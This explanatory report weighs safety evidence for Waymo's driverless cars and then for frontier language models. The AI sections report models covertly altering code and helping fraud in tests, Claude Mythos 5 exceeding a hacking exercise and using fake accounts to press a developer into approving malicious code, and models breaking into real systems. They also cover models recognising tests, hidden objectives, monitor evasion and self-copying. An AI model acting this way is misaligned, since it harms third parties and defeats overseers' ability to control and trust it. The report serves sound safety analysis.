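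Starting again from zero is too strict if most of the system is unchanged and the developer has tested the update. In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reliability researcher makes a related point about Kalra and Paddock, arguing that nobody puts a car on the road without other reasons to trust it, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to those reasons. Suppose the car's true death rate is either 0.1 or 2 per 100 million miles. After 100 million miles without a death, someone who initially gave the higher rate a 10% probability should lower that to 1.6%, while someone who started at 50% should still be at 13%. The conclusion that the same miles justify therefore depends on how good the earlier evidence was.

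### Waymo's record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas covered by its published comparison. For that comparison, Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of who was at fault, and estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

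| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| – between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| – one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
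| – pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (85–97%) |
| – cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |

The intervals here come from the usual formula for counts of rare events and treat the human benchmark as exact, so they account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for a badly chosen benchmark. Some totals are calculated from Waymo's rounded percentages.

The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, where the driver behind is often at fault. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier study by Waymo's researchers, used the same approach to divide crashes over 56.7 million miles into 11 types.

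### Checking the comparison

Outsiders have tested Waymo's claim using its mileage figures and the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is one such test, done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Companies had to report even scrapes, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

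The analysis included 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. For cyclists the ratio was 1.19, but it was based on only three crashes, and its interval of 0.38 to 3.69 is too wide to show whether Waymo was better or worse.

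The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers judged too minor to report to the police. Federal records listed police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor. If the same share applied to Waymo's 308 excluded driverless crashes, counting those with police involvement would add about 49 crashes and shrink the reduction from 68% to 44%, which would still leave Waymo well ahead. The 44% figure is probably too low, since the police may attend a minor crash because a driverless car is involved.

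The companies also write the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify crash reports from all operators of driverless cars. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other party. The model, given only the written descriptions, classified seven of these the same way. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they can't learn from a description what the company left out.

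Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was the rear car only about 12% as often as it was the front car. These results support Waymo's pattern by crash type but can't show how often any company's cars crash. Most other companies don't publish their mileage, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common standard for comparing safety claims.

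Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have no occupants to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones, but counting only occupied cars raised the driverless figure to 44%. Empty cars explain about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, because empty seats don't reduce the number of airbag crashes.

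### Which human driver?

Waymo and the IIHS both found about 80% fewer injury crashes overall, but they used very different benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for injuries that drivers never report. Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes from the whole urban area, with no such allowance. They also applied a stricter test for which Waymo crashes counted as injury crashes. The two differences largely cancelled out in the overall result but not in San Francisco, where the reduction was 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by the IIHS's.

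Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. They are the right comparison for predicting what happens if driverless cars replace average drivers, but are less suitable for deciding whether a car drives as well as a careful person. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cause half of all injury crashes but drive few of the miles. Without them, the human crash rate would be about half as high, and Waymo's 82% reduction would become 64%. Waymo uses a model of an attentive, sober driver to test collision avoidance, but says that nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate.

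Taxi drivers are another possible benchmark, since robotaxis compete with them, but reliable data for the comparison are still missing. In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers, whom they described as 14 times safer than the city's average driver. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* put Waymo's rate of deaths and serious injuries at one and a half times that of the for-hire drivers. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*.

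Zipper adds that cheap, pleasant robotaxis could increase traffic and so total crashes. At Waymo's current crash rates, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. That could happen if most passengers would otherwise have taken a train, but the threshold would be hard to reach if most would have taken a car.

### What the mileage can settle

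The evidence is now strong that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the city streets where they operate. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Zipper in January 2026 that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of the subject. The IIHS study has since provided one, although its mileage data come from Waymo. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* points out that other researchers could have used Waymo's public data earlier.

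The result doesn't extend to motorways, which both comparisons exclude, or to snow, which is rare in these cities. It also leaves some outcomes uncertain in some cities. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injuries, which its data show as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have had none about 15% of the time.

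It is still uncertain whether Waymo's cars have a higher or lower death rate than human drivers. In their first 127 million miles, they were involved in two fatal crashes, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. From these figures, Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, calculated a higher death rate than that of American drivers, who average about one death every 80 million miles. But two deaths in 127 million miles are compatible with any rate from 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, and the human rate of 1.25 is well inside that range.

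The calculation also counts deaths differently for Waymo and for human drivers. If two human drivers collide and someone dies, national figures count one death against the miles of both cars. If a Waymo collides with a human driver and someone dies, the calculation counts the death against Waymo's miles alone. Waymo describes the same problem with ordinary crashes, noting that in 2022 Americans had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

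Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths, and Koopman estimates that it will need about two billion. His older post, *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, suggested that Waymo might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. The fleet has since grown quickly. It drove about 144 million miles between September 2025 and June 2026, and at that pace would reach two billion in about nine years.

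### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up under a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the kerb, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres).

A crash rate would count the Cruise crash as one injury crash whether the car had dragged the pedestrian or stayed still. The human driver caused the first impact, so a count of crashes by fault might leave Cruise out. Yet the robotaxi's designers could have prevented the dragging more easily than any other part of the crash, and most human drivers would probably have stopped.

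Cruise later admitted that a report to federal regulators had left out the dragging. California suspended its driverless permits within weeks of the incident and fined it after concluding that it had not been fully truthful, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024. The omission also matters for the statistics, because the federal crash data consist of what companies choose to write in their reports.

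Accounts of individual crashes give some information about a company's procedures that averages leave out. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News, 2026, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*). Police said the Waymo stopped (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*). In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Two cases can't show how reliable the company's procedures are.

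Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. The following month in Austin, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer to a query from one of the cars, which then passed a bus whose stop arms were still out. The NTSB reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus and that there was no crash.

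### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can cover behaviour that crash rates miss, and developers can write it before the car has driven many miles. The invented safety case fragment below addresses what happened in the Cruise collision.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | After hitting someone, the car stays still until nobody is under or against it. |
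| Argument | The car detects any contact with a person and stops. It moves again only after a remote assistant has checked its cameras. |
| Evidence | In 500 staged collisions with dummies, the car stopped and stayed still every time. |
| Rebuttal | All the dummies were standing in front of the car. Another vehicle could throw a person underneath it, where the cameras can't see. |
| Response | Fit a sensor under the car and repeat the tests with dummies there. Until then, keep the car still after every collision. |

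With no failures, 500 successes show with 95% confidence that the car fails in less than 0.6% of collisions like the staged ones. This bound comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials. The rebuttal identifies a kind of collision that the figure doesn't cover, so 5,000 more tests with standing dummies would not answer it. The school bus case in Austin suggests another rebuttal, that the remote assistant may be wrong. The developer would then need evidence about how often assistants make mistakes and what the car does when they do.

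UL 4600, a voluntary standard written mainly by Koopman and first published in 2020, explains what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover. It lists hazards and topics, including maintenance, passengers and people outside the vehicle, and the developer must address each one or justify leaving it out. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum mileage. An independent assessor checks the case. The developer must also choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption once the vehicle is in service. For the fragment above, one such measurement could be how often a car moves after a collision before an assistant has replied. The standard makes it harder to overlook a known hazard, but the assessor still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

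A learned component needs an argument of its own. AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, builds one in six stages. For a pedestrian detector, the developer would:

1. establish what the car needs from the detector, such as enough warning to stop;
2. turn this into requirements for the model, such as never missing the same nearby pedestrian in more than three pictures in a row;
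3. show that the data cover the relevant people, places, light and weather;
4. record how the model was trained and why that design was chosen;
5. test the model against the requirements on data that its developers have not used;
6. check that it still works inside the car, and decide how to detect failures in use.

The second stage deals with the problem in the 10,000-sightings example. A detector that misses one person 100 times fails this requirement, while one that misses 100 people once each can pass. But AMLAS depends on the first stage being right. If the car's engineers never require the detector to notice a person underneath the car, it may lack that ability even when the argument that it meets its requirements is perfect.

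Waymo has published its general approach to safety. Before it releases new software, it tests the vehicle's design, its driving and the company's operations against acceptance criteria. The goal is "absence of unreasonable risk", and the company explains in a safety case why it thinks it has met this goal. After release, Waymo uses crash data to check whether its process worked, but says the data are not meant to establish what is safe enough. It has also had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance. Waymo hasn't published the complete safety case, however, so outsiders can't examine every criterion or the evidence that the software meets it.

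### Simulation as evidence

Much of the evidence in a driverless car's safety case comes from simulation, which can repeat rare events without endangering anyone. Suppose a child runs into the road in front of a car once every 100,000 miles, and the car hits the child in one of every 1,000 simulated cases. The expected rate is one collision per 100 million miles. More simulations will make the 1 in 1,000 estimate more precise, but how often children run out has to be measured on real streets. If they run out three times as often as assumed, the true collision rate is three times as high.

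The simulated cases must also resemble real ones. In the simplest method, developers replay a recorded drive with new software in control. The other road users repeat their recorded movements even if the car does something different, so a simulated cyclist may ride into a car that has stopped. More advanced simulators use models of how people react, and those models need testing too. Developers can test them by recreating real encounters that weren't used to build the simulator, then comparing the simulated braking, distances and outcomes with the real ones. A simulator that has been tested successfully for dry roads in Phoenix still needs a separate check for rain.

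Waymo reports a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which are too rare to measure from driving on the road. But the study included only situations in which people had crashed, so it can't show how often driverless cars would kill someone through the mistakes that they make and people rarely do. Zipper mentions driverless cars that drove into flood water or through an active crime scene.

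### The risk of confirmation bias

People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they may look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this objection in 2011 and recommended that engineers instead try to show how a system could be unsafe. A well-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. An official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

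Supporters reply that a good safety case includes the search for faults. The people who write it must record every serious rebuttal and may not mark one as resolved without new evidence, and an assessor from outside the company looks for more rebuttals. Regulators can require the developer to state in advance which results would make it withdraw a claim. These rules would have helped with the fragment above, where the weakness was easy to see once someone had to write a rebuttal. They help less if the company pays the assessor or decides which incidents the assessor hears about, and there is little experimental evidence on how much bias they remove.

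Like safety cases, crash-rate comparisons can be biased, since a developer can choose a flattering benchmark or stop testing after a good month. A written argument has the advantage that critics can identify the step that fails, provided the company lets them read it. Even regulators did not at first receive a full account of the Cruise crash.

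## Frontier language models: what tests can and cannot show

A driverless car has one main task, and people broadly agree on what counts as a crash, whereas a large language model generates text in response to almost any request. The most capable models, known as frontier models, can also plan, write software, search the web and run programs. A model working this way is called an agent, and it may take hundreds of steps before anyone checks the result.

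Open-ended tasks have no single correct answer to check a model's output against. In breast screening, a model's predictions can be checked against later tests, which usually show whether a woman had cancer. But if someone asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test, many different repairs would be acceptable, though deleting the test would not be. Each result has to be judged individually, and developers often use another language model to do this, which makes mistakes of its own.

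The possible harms are open-ended too. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulated high-stakes tasks in which frontier models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These case studies show that such failures can occur, but not how often. Testers also tend to find only the harms they think to look for.

### Right once or right every time

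A single try can overstate how reliable a model is, even when a question has one right answer. In a consistency test, researchers ask each question several times, sometimes in slightly different forms, and count it as correct only if the model gets it right every time.

A model that answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try may fail the same 3% every time. Repeating the questions then changes nothing, and users can learn what to avoid. But the model may instead have a 3% chance of failing each question, in which case it will answer only 86% of questions (0.97⁵) correctly five times in a row. An agent with that error rate at each step would complete 50 steps without a mistake only 22% of the time, though it might notice and correct some of its mistakes.

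Consistency matters more for certification than the score on a single try, because one bad action can cause harm. But a model that answers easy questions consistently may still act badly when a task creates an incentive to do so.

### Whether models look before they act

Safety tests usually give a model the relevant facts and check how it uses them. In practice, an agent may have to look for those facts, and it can do harm by not looking. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tests whether four models from OpenAI and Anthropic look for such facts before they act.

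In each scenario, the model had to decide whether to deploy a system in a field such as health care or fraud detection. It could first inspect safety evidence, usually with a penalty, or deploy at once. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Tafveez created 900 scenarios by varying the probability of a problem, its severity, the penalty for inspecting the evidence and how the model could access it. He ran each model five times on every scenario.

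The points imply a rule for when to look. Let p be the probability of a problem and k the cost of inspecting. Suppose that an undetected problem always causes a failure, and that the model cancels if it finds one. Then

expected points if it inspects = 100(1 − p) − k,

expected points if it skips = 100(1 − p) − 150p.

Inspecting is better when its cost, k, is less than 150p, where p is the probability of a problem. That threshold is 15 points if p is 10% and 105 points if p is 70%. The numeric costs were 0, 10, 30 and 60 points, so a model that followed the rule would inspect only at 0 and 10 points when a problem was unlikely, and at all four costs when it was likely.

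| Model | Inspected overall | Negligible severity | High severity | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | Nearly 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

When the chance of a problem rose from 10% to 70%, three of the models increased their inspection rate by only 13 to 21 percentage points. The severity of the problem had a much larger effect, although it didn't change the points. The weak response to probability is harder to defend than the response to severity, which may be reasonable because the points leave out harm to patients or customers that a careful person would consider.

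The models also looked less often when looking carried a penalty. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four always looked when there was no penalty. With a penalty of 60 points, Opus 4.8 looked 72% of the time, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 about a third of the time, and o3 18% of the time. Tafveez chose some of these scenarios because the models had been inconsistent on them, so the figures don't measure how often models skip evidence in general.

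People sometimes avoid information because it would oblige them to act. Tafveez found little sign of this in the models, with o3 a partial exception. When inspecting was free but could lead to a delay or cancellation, o3 inspected only 40% of the time. When it would still have to fix any problem but the project was no longer at risk of cancellation, it inspected 86% of the time. The threat to its points apparently deterred o3 more than the duty to fix problems did.

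The models' explanations were a poor guide to their decisions. Nearly all of the explanations described weighing probabilities and costs. Tafveez tested this by changing one detail at a time in cases where a model had skipped the evidence. Removing the cost reversed the decision in at least 91% of these cases for every model. Raising the chance of a problem to 70% reversed the decision in 66% of cases for Opus 4.8, but in only 9% to 30% for the others.

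Once the models had seen a finding that required them to stop, they responded correctly in 88% to 100% of cases. A test that supplied the finding at the start would therefore have missed most of the difference between o3 and Opus 4.8. These models are older than their makers' best current ones, and real work isn't scored in points. A hospital considering an agent could still use this design to measure how often the agent checks a patient's allergies when checking takes time.

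### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave better in a test because it detects cues that it is being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, and it detects 90% of tests. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the rule of three used for driverless cars would normally put the failure rate below 0.1%. But only the 300 or so tests that the model didn't detect are informative, so the limit rises to 1%. If the model detects every test, the results set no limit on the failure rate.

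Nobody knows what share of tests a model recognises as tests. Researchers can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also make tests more realistic, as Anthropic did with version 2.0 of Petri, its tool for automated behavioural tests.

A recent incident shows how hard test results can be to interpret. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that accompany Anthropic's public models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to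 press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. That rate applies only to this exercise, but it is far too high for an agent with internet access. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. More runs of the same exercise can't show which explanation is right, since either one would lead to good behaviour there. Researchers would have to vary how realistic the exercise seems, or find signs of recognition in the model's internal computations.

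A model may also behave worse because it believes it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the models online, and they broke into real systems. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the error was a better explanation for such incidents than misaligned goals, and later retreated from that claim. The error explains how the models got online, but it doesn't show that they would have stopped if they had realised the systems were real.

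The search for these incidents also shows how easily records can mislead. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a group of transcripts that included a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The wider search is much better evidence, but Claude would not have reviewed an incident that the scan missed.

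### Reading a model's activations

If outputs can mislead, researchers may look for structural evidence instead. When a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small model that predicts something from these numbers. If h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, the probe's score is

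1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))).

The probe is a logistic regression, like Epic's first sepsis alarm, but its inputs are activations instead of items from a patient's record. To train it, researchers run the language model on examples with known labels, save the activations from one layer, and find the weights that best predict the labels. The probe takes little compute to run and can give a score before the model generates any text.

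What a probe measures depends on the labels used to train it. In one example from *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Llama, an open model from Meta, for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and Llama refused. A probe trained to detect harmful requests scored the request at 0.998, while one trained to predict harmful replies scored it at 0.069. Both were right, because the request was harmful but Llama's refusal wasn't.

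A developer who used the request probe to monitor replies would get a misleading result. Suppose half of 1,000 requests are harmful and the model complies with only 20 of them. A perfect request probe flags all 500 harmful requests, but only 4% of those get a harmful reply. Its AUC is 1 for harmful requests but about 0.76 for harmful replies, counting ties as half. It also doesn't distinguish the 20 harmful requests that the model complies with from the other 480, which is the distinction the developer most needs.

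Changing the labels largely fixes this. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the reply would be harmful, and tested them on requests not in the training data. The AUC was 0.983 for Llama and between 0.889 and 0.938 for three other models. Among harmful requests alone, it was still 0.973 for Llama, so the probe was doing more than detecting harmful requests. But the labels came from other language models, so the probe could have learned any mistakes those models shared.

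The rest of the audit shows other ways a probe can look better than it is. In an earlier round, the test items' numbering correlated with their labels, and some requests appeared in both the training and test data. In another scenario, the length of Llama's reply predicted the label almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995, so a probe could have done well without detecting anything about safety. How good the probes looked also depended on what they were compared with. They beat a crude search for refusal phrases by about 0.4 in AUC, but were no better at predicting harmful replies than the best of the language models that read the replies themselves.

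Li and colleagues also attacked their earlier probes by making limited changes to the activations. This reversed the probe's ranking in all ten configurations they tested. The attack is a worst case, because an ordinary user can't edit activations directly. Three methods for testing whether the features found by a probe cause the model's behaviour gave conflicting results for all four models, so a probe can predict a reply well without showing what causes it.

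### How far internal checks can be trusted

Anyone can download an open model and remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) tests a way to detect this by measuring how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are in the model's activations. The method classified 10 of 14 models correctly (71%) when Messenger set the cutoffs without using the model under test. With so few models, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 88%.

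The tool caught a model that complied with 95% of harmful requests, although its label suggested that its safety training was normal. But the tool passed another model that complied with 97%. That model's activations separated harmful from harmless prompts as clearly as those of models that refuse, so its training had changed its behaviour without changing what the tool measured. Its outputs on twenty ordinary test prompts revealed the fault.

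Anthropic has one of the largest teams working on such methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team long aimed to understand neural networks completely, but now prioritises work that can improve safety within about 18 months. The team has made progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and the company already uses monitors based on them, but Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

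Lindsey also argues that internal methods are needed because developers now depend heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, which may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Outputs may therefore become less informative before internal methods are ready to replace them.

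### Showing that a hidden objective is absent

The hardest claims to check are claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective (an aim it pursues in some situations without its developers knowing). *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no behavioural test can verify such a claim. A model that suppresses its objective during tests produces the same results as a model that never had one. This resembles the theorem about models that no output test can tell apart, except that the unusual condition here is that the model is not being tested.

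The argument is sound if "verify" means "prove", but evidence can make a claim less likely without disproving it. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit would expose such an objective 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

A second, equally good and independent audit would lower the probability to 0.4%. But if the model passed the first audit by recognising it as a test, it may pass the second in the same way, and the probability would stay near 2.2%. A test that could fail for a different reason is therefore more useful than another similar test.

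The 80% is the weakest number in this calculation. Researchers can estimate it by training models to have a bad objective and seeing whether auditors find it. Anthropic did this with models trained to sabotage the company overtly, and found that its audits could catch them. Subtler sabotage would be harder to catch, and an objective that arises by accident may differ from one that researchers plant.

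Seth and Sankarapu think internal evidence is necessary for these claims. They cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies and raised false alarms on 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare. If 100 replies in a million are deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. Researchers also need labelled examples to train a probe, and they have no examples of an objective that nobody knows about.

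In one exercise, teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The teams with interpretability tools did better than a team that had neither the tools nor access to the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

Their conclusion is more modest than their title. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias, and that internal methods cannot yet support claims of absence on their own. They propose that laws limit the weight given to behavioural evidence, and that developers let outside evaluators use probes, compare models before and after training, and alter activations to see how the output changes. These are reasonable additions, but evaluators would still need to report how often each method misses a known fault, as Messenger did.

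### What the law requires of developers

The European Union and California both impose duties on frontier developers. Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which by default include those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

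California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how involved outside evaluators were. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

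Seth and Sankarapu compare the evidence that such rules presuppose with the access that outside evaluators have. They judge that better access could close the gap for Article 55, but that the access needed for SB 53 isn't yet available on any scale. They also note that an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required more outside checking. They list penalties among the features that California dropped, but SB 53 does have civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

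Both laws mainly require developers to assess risks, act on them and disclose what they did, much as the EU's rules for high-risk systems do for schools and hospitals. Neither requires proof that a model has no hidden objective, so a developer can comply with a careful assessment that rests on weak evidence. Seth and Sankarapu similarly distinguish satisfying a law from giving outsiders the means to check the underlying claim.

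### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is one of the most detailed assessments of this kind. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic considers the danger that a model with wide access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them, for example by altering the results of safety research.

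The argument is a kind of safety case. Anthropic considers known misbehaviour, unknown misalignment that would appear in most situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in some. For each, it asks how likely it is, how much harm it could do, and whether safeguards would stop it.

| Claim | Main support | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The models probably can't undermine oversight without detection | Anthropic's assessment of their covert abilities | Their abilities may be greater than they appear |
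| Known misbehaviour would cause little catastrophic harm | In known cases, the models seemed to be trying to complete their tasks | Deliberately poor work is hard to detect |
| Severe misalignment in most situations is very unlikely | No sign of it in earlier models, in training or in alignment tests | The models may recognise tests |
| Severe misalignment in particular situations would cause little harm | Weaker versions of the same evidence, and the many steps a model would have to get right | Rare triggers are hard to find |
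| Safeguards would probably stop most of these harms in time | A model would have to try repeatedly, and monitors would probably catch an attempt | Monitors may miss every attempt for the same reason |
| Anthropic has considered the main dangers | It analysed eight ways that a catastrophe could begin | It may have overlooked others |
| Nobody has deliberately built misalignment into a model | This would be hard to do unnoticed, and few people have a motive | The motive and the difficulty are hard to measure |

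Most of the other claims depend on the one about covert abilities. Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment, which is reassuring only if severe misalignment would have left visible evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that the models' covert abilities may be stronger than it believes, that abilities may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

Some of the supporting evidence is indirect. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models and found them easy to identify. It also doubts that ordinary training would produce misalignment as severe, though it became less confident after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. The report came out ten days after AISI described the Mythos 5 incident, before Anthropic had reviewed the transcripts. Anthropic published its own analysis in October.

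The claim about safeguards depends on the model making repeated attempts. Suppose a model makes 20 harmful attempts, half of them where a monitor operates, and the monitor catches 30% of those it sees. Each attempt then has a 15% chance of detection, and the chance that all 20 escape detection is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. This is reassuring if the harm builds up slowly and people can reverse it. But the first attempt has an 85% chance of escaping detection, and one may be enough if the model copies itself to an outside computer. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is wrong if the monitor can't recognise that kind of action and so misses all 20.

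A safeguard must also be running, and a test of how well it works does not show whether it is. According to The Next Web, the report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not operate on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026.

### What METR found wanting

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

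A model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe may pose little risk even if it is badly misaligned. But this reason for considering a model safe weakens as models become more capable, whereas evidence of good alignment or strong monitoring might carry over to the next model. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If the methods would reach the same verdict either way, that verdict is weak evidence about the risk.

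They had particular doubts about Anthropic's monitoring, which they thought was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, so readers of that version could not have found the weakness themselves. It most directly affects the claim about safeguards. It also weakens the claims based on never having seen severe misalignment, because those claims assume that someone would have noticed it.

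METR (2026) had raised a related problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and worried that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened the alignment assessment. The same limitation appears in the August report.

The October review is a useful check on the report's reasoning but a weaker one on its facts, because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not independently test the models. METR describes the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after the company's comments, and none affected the review's conclusions.

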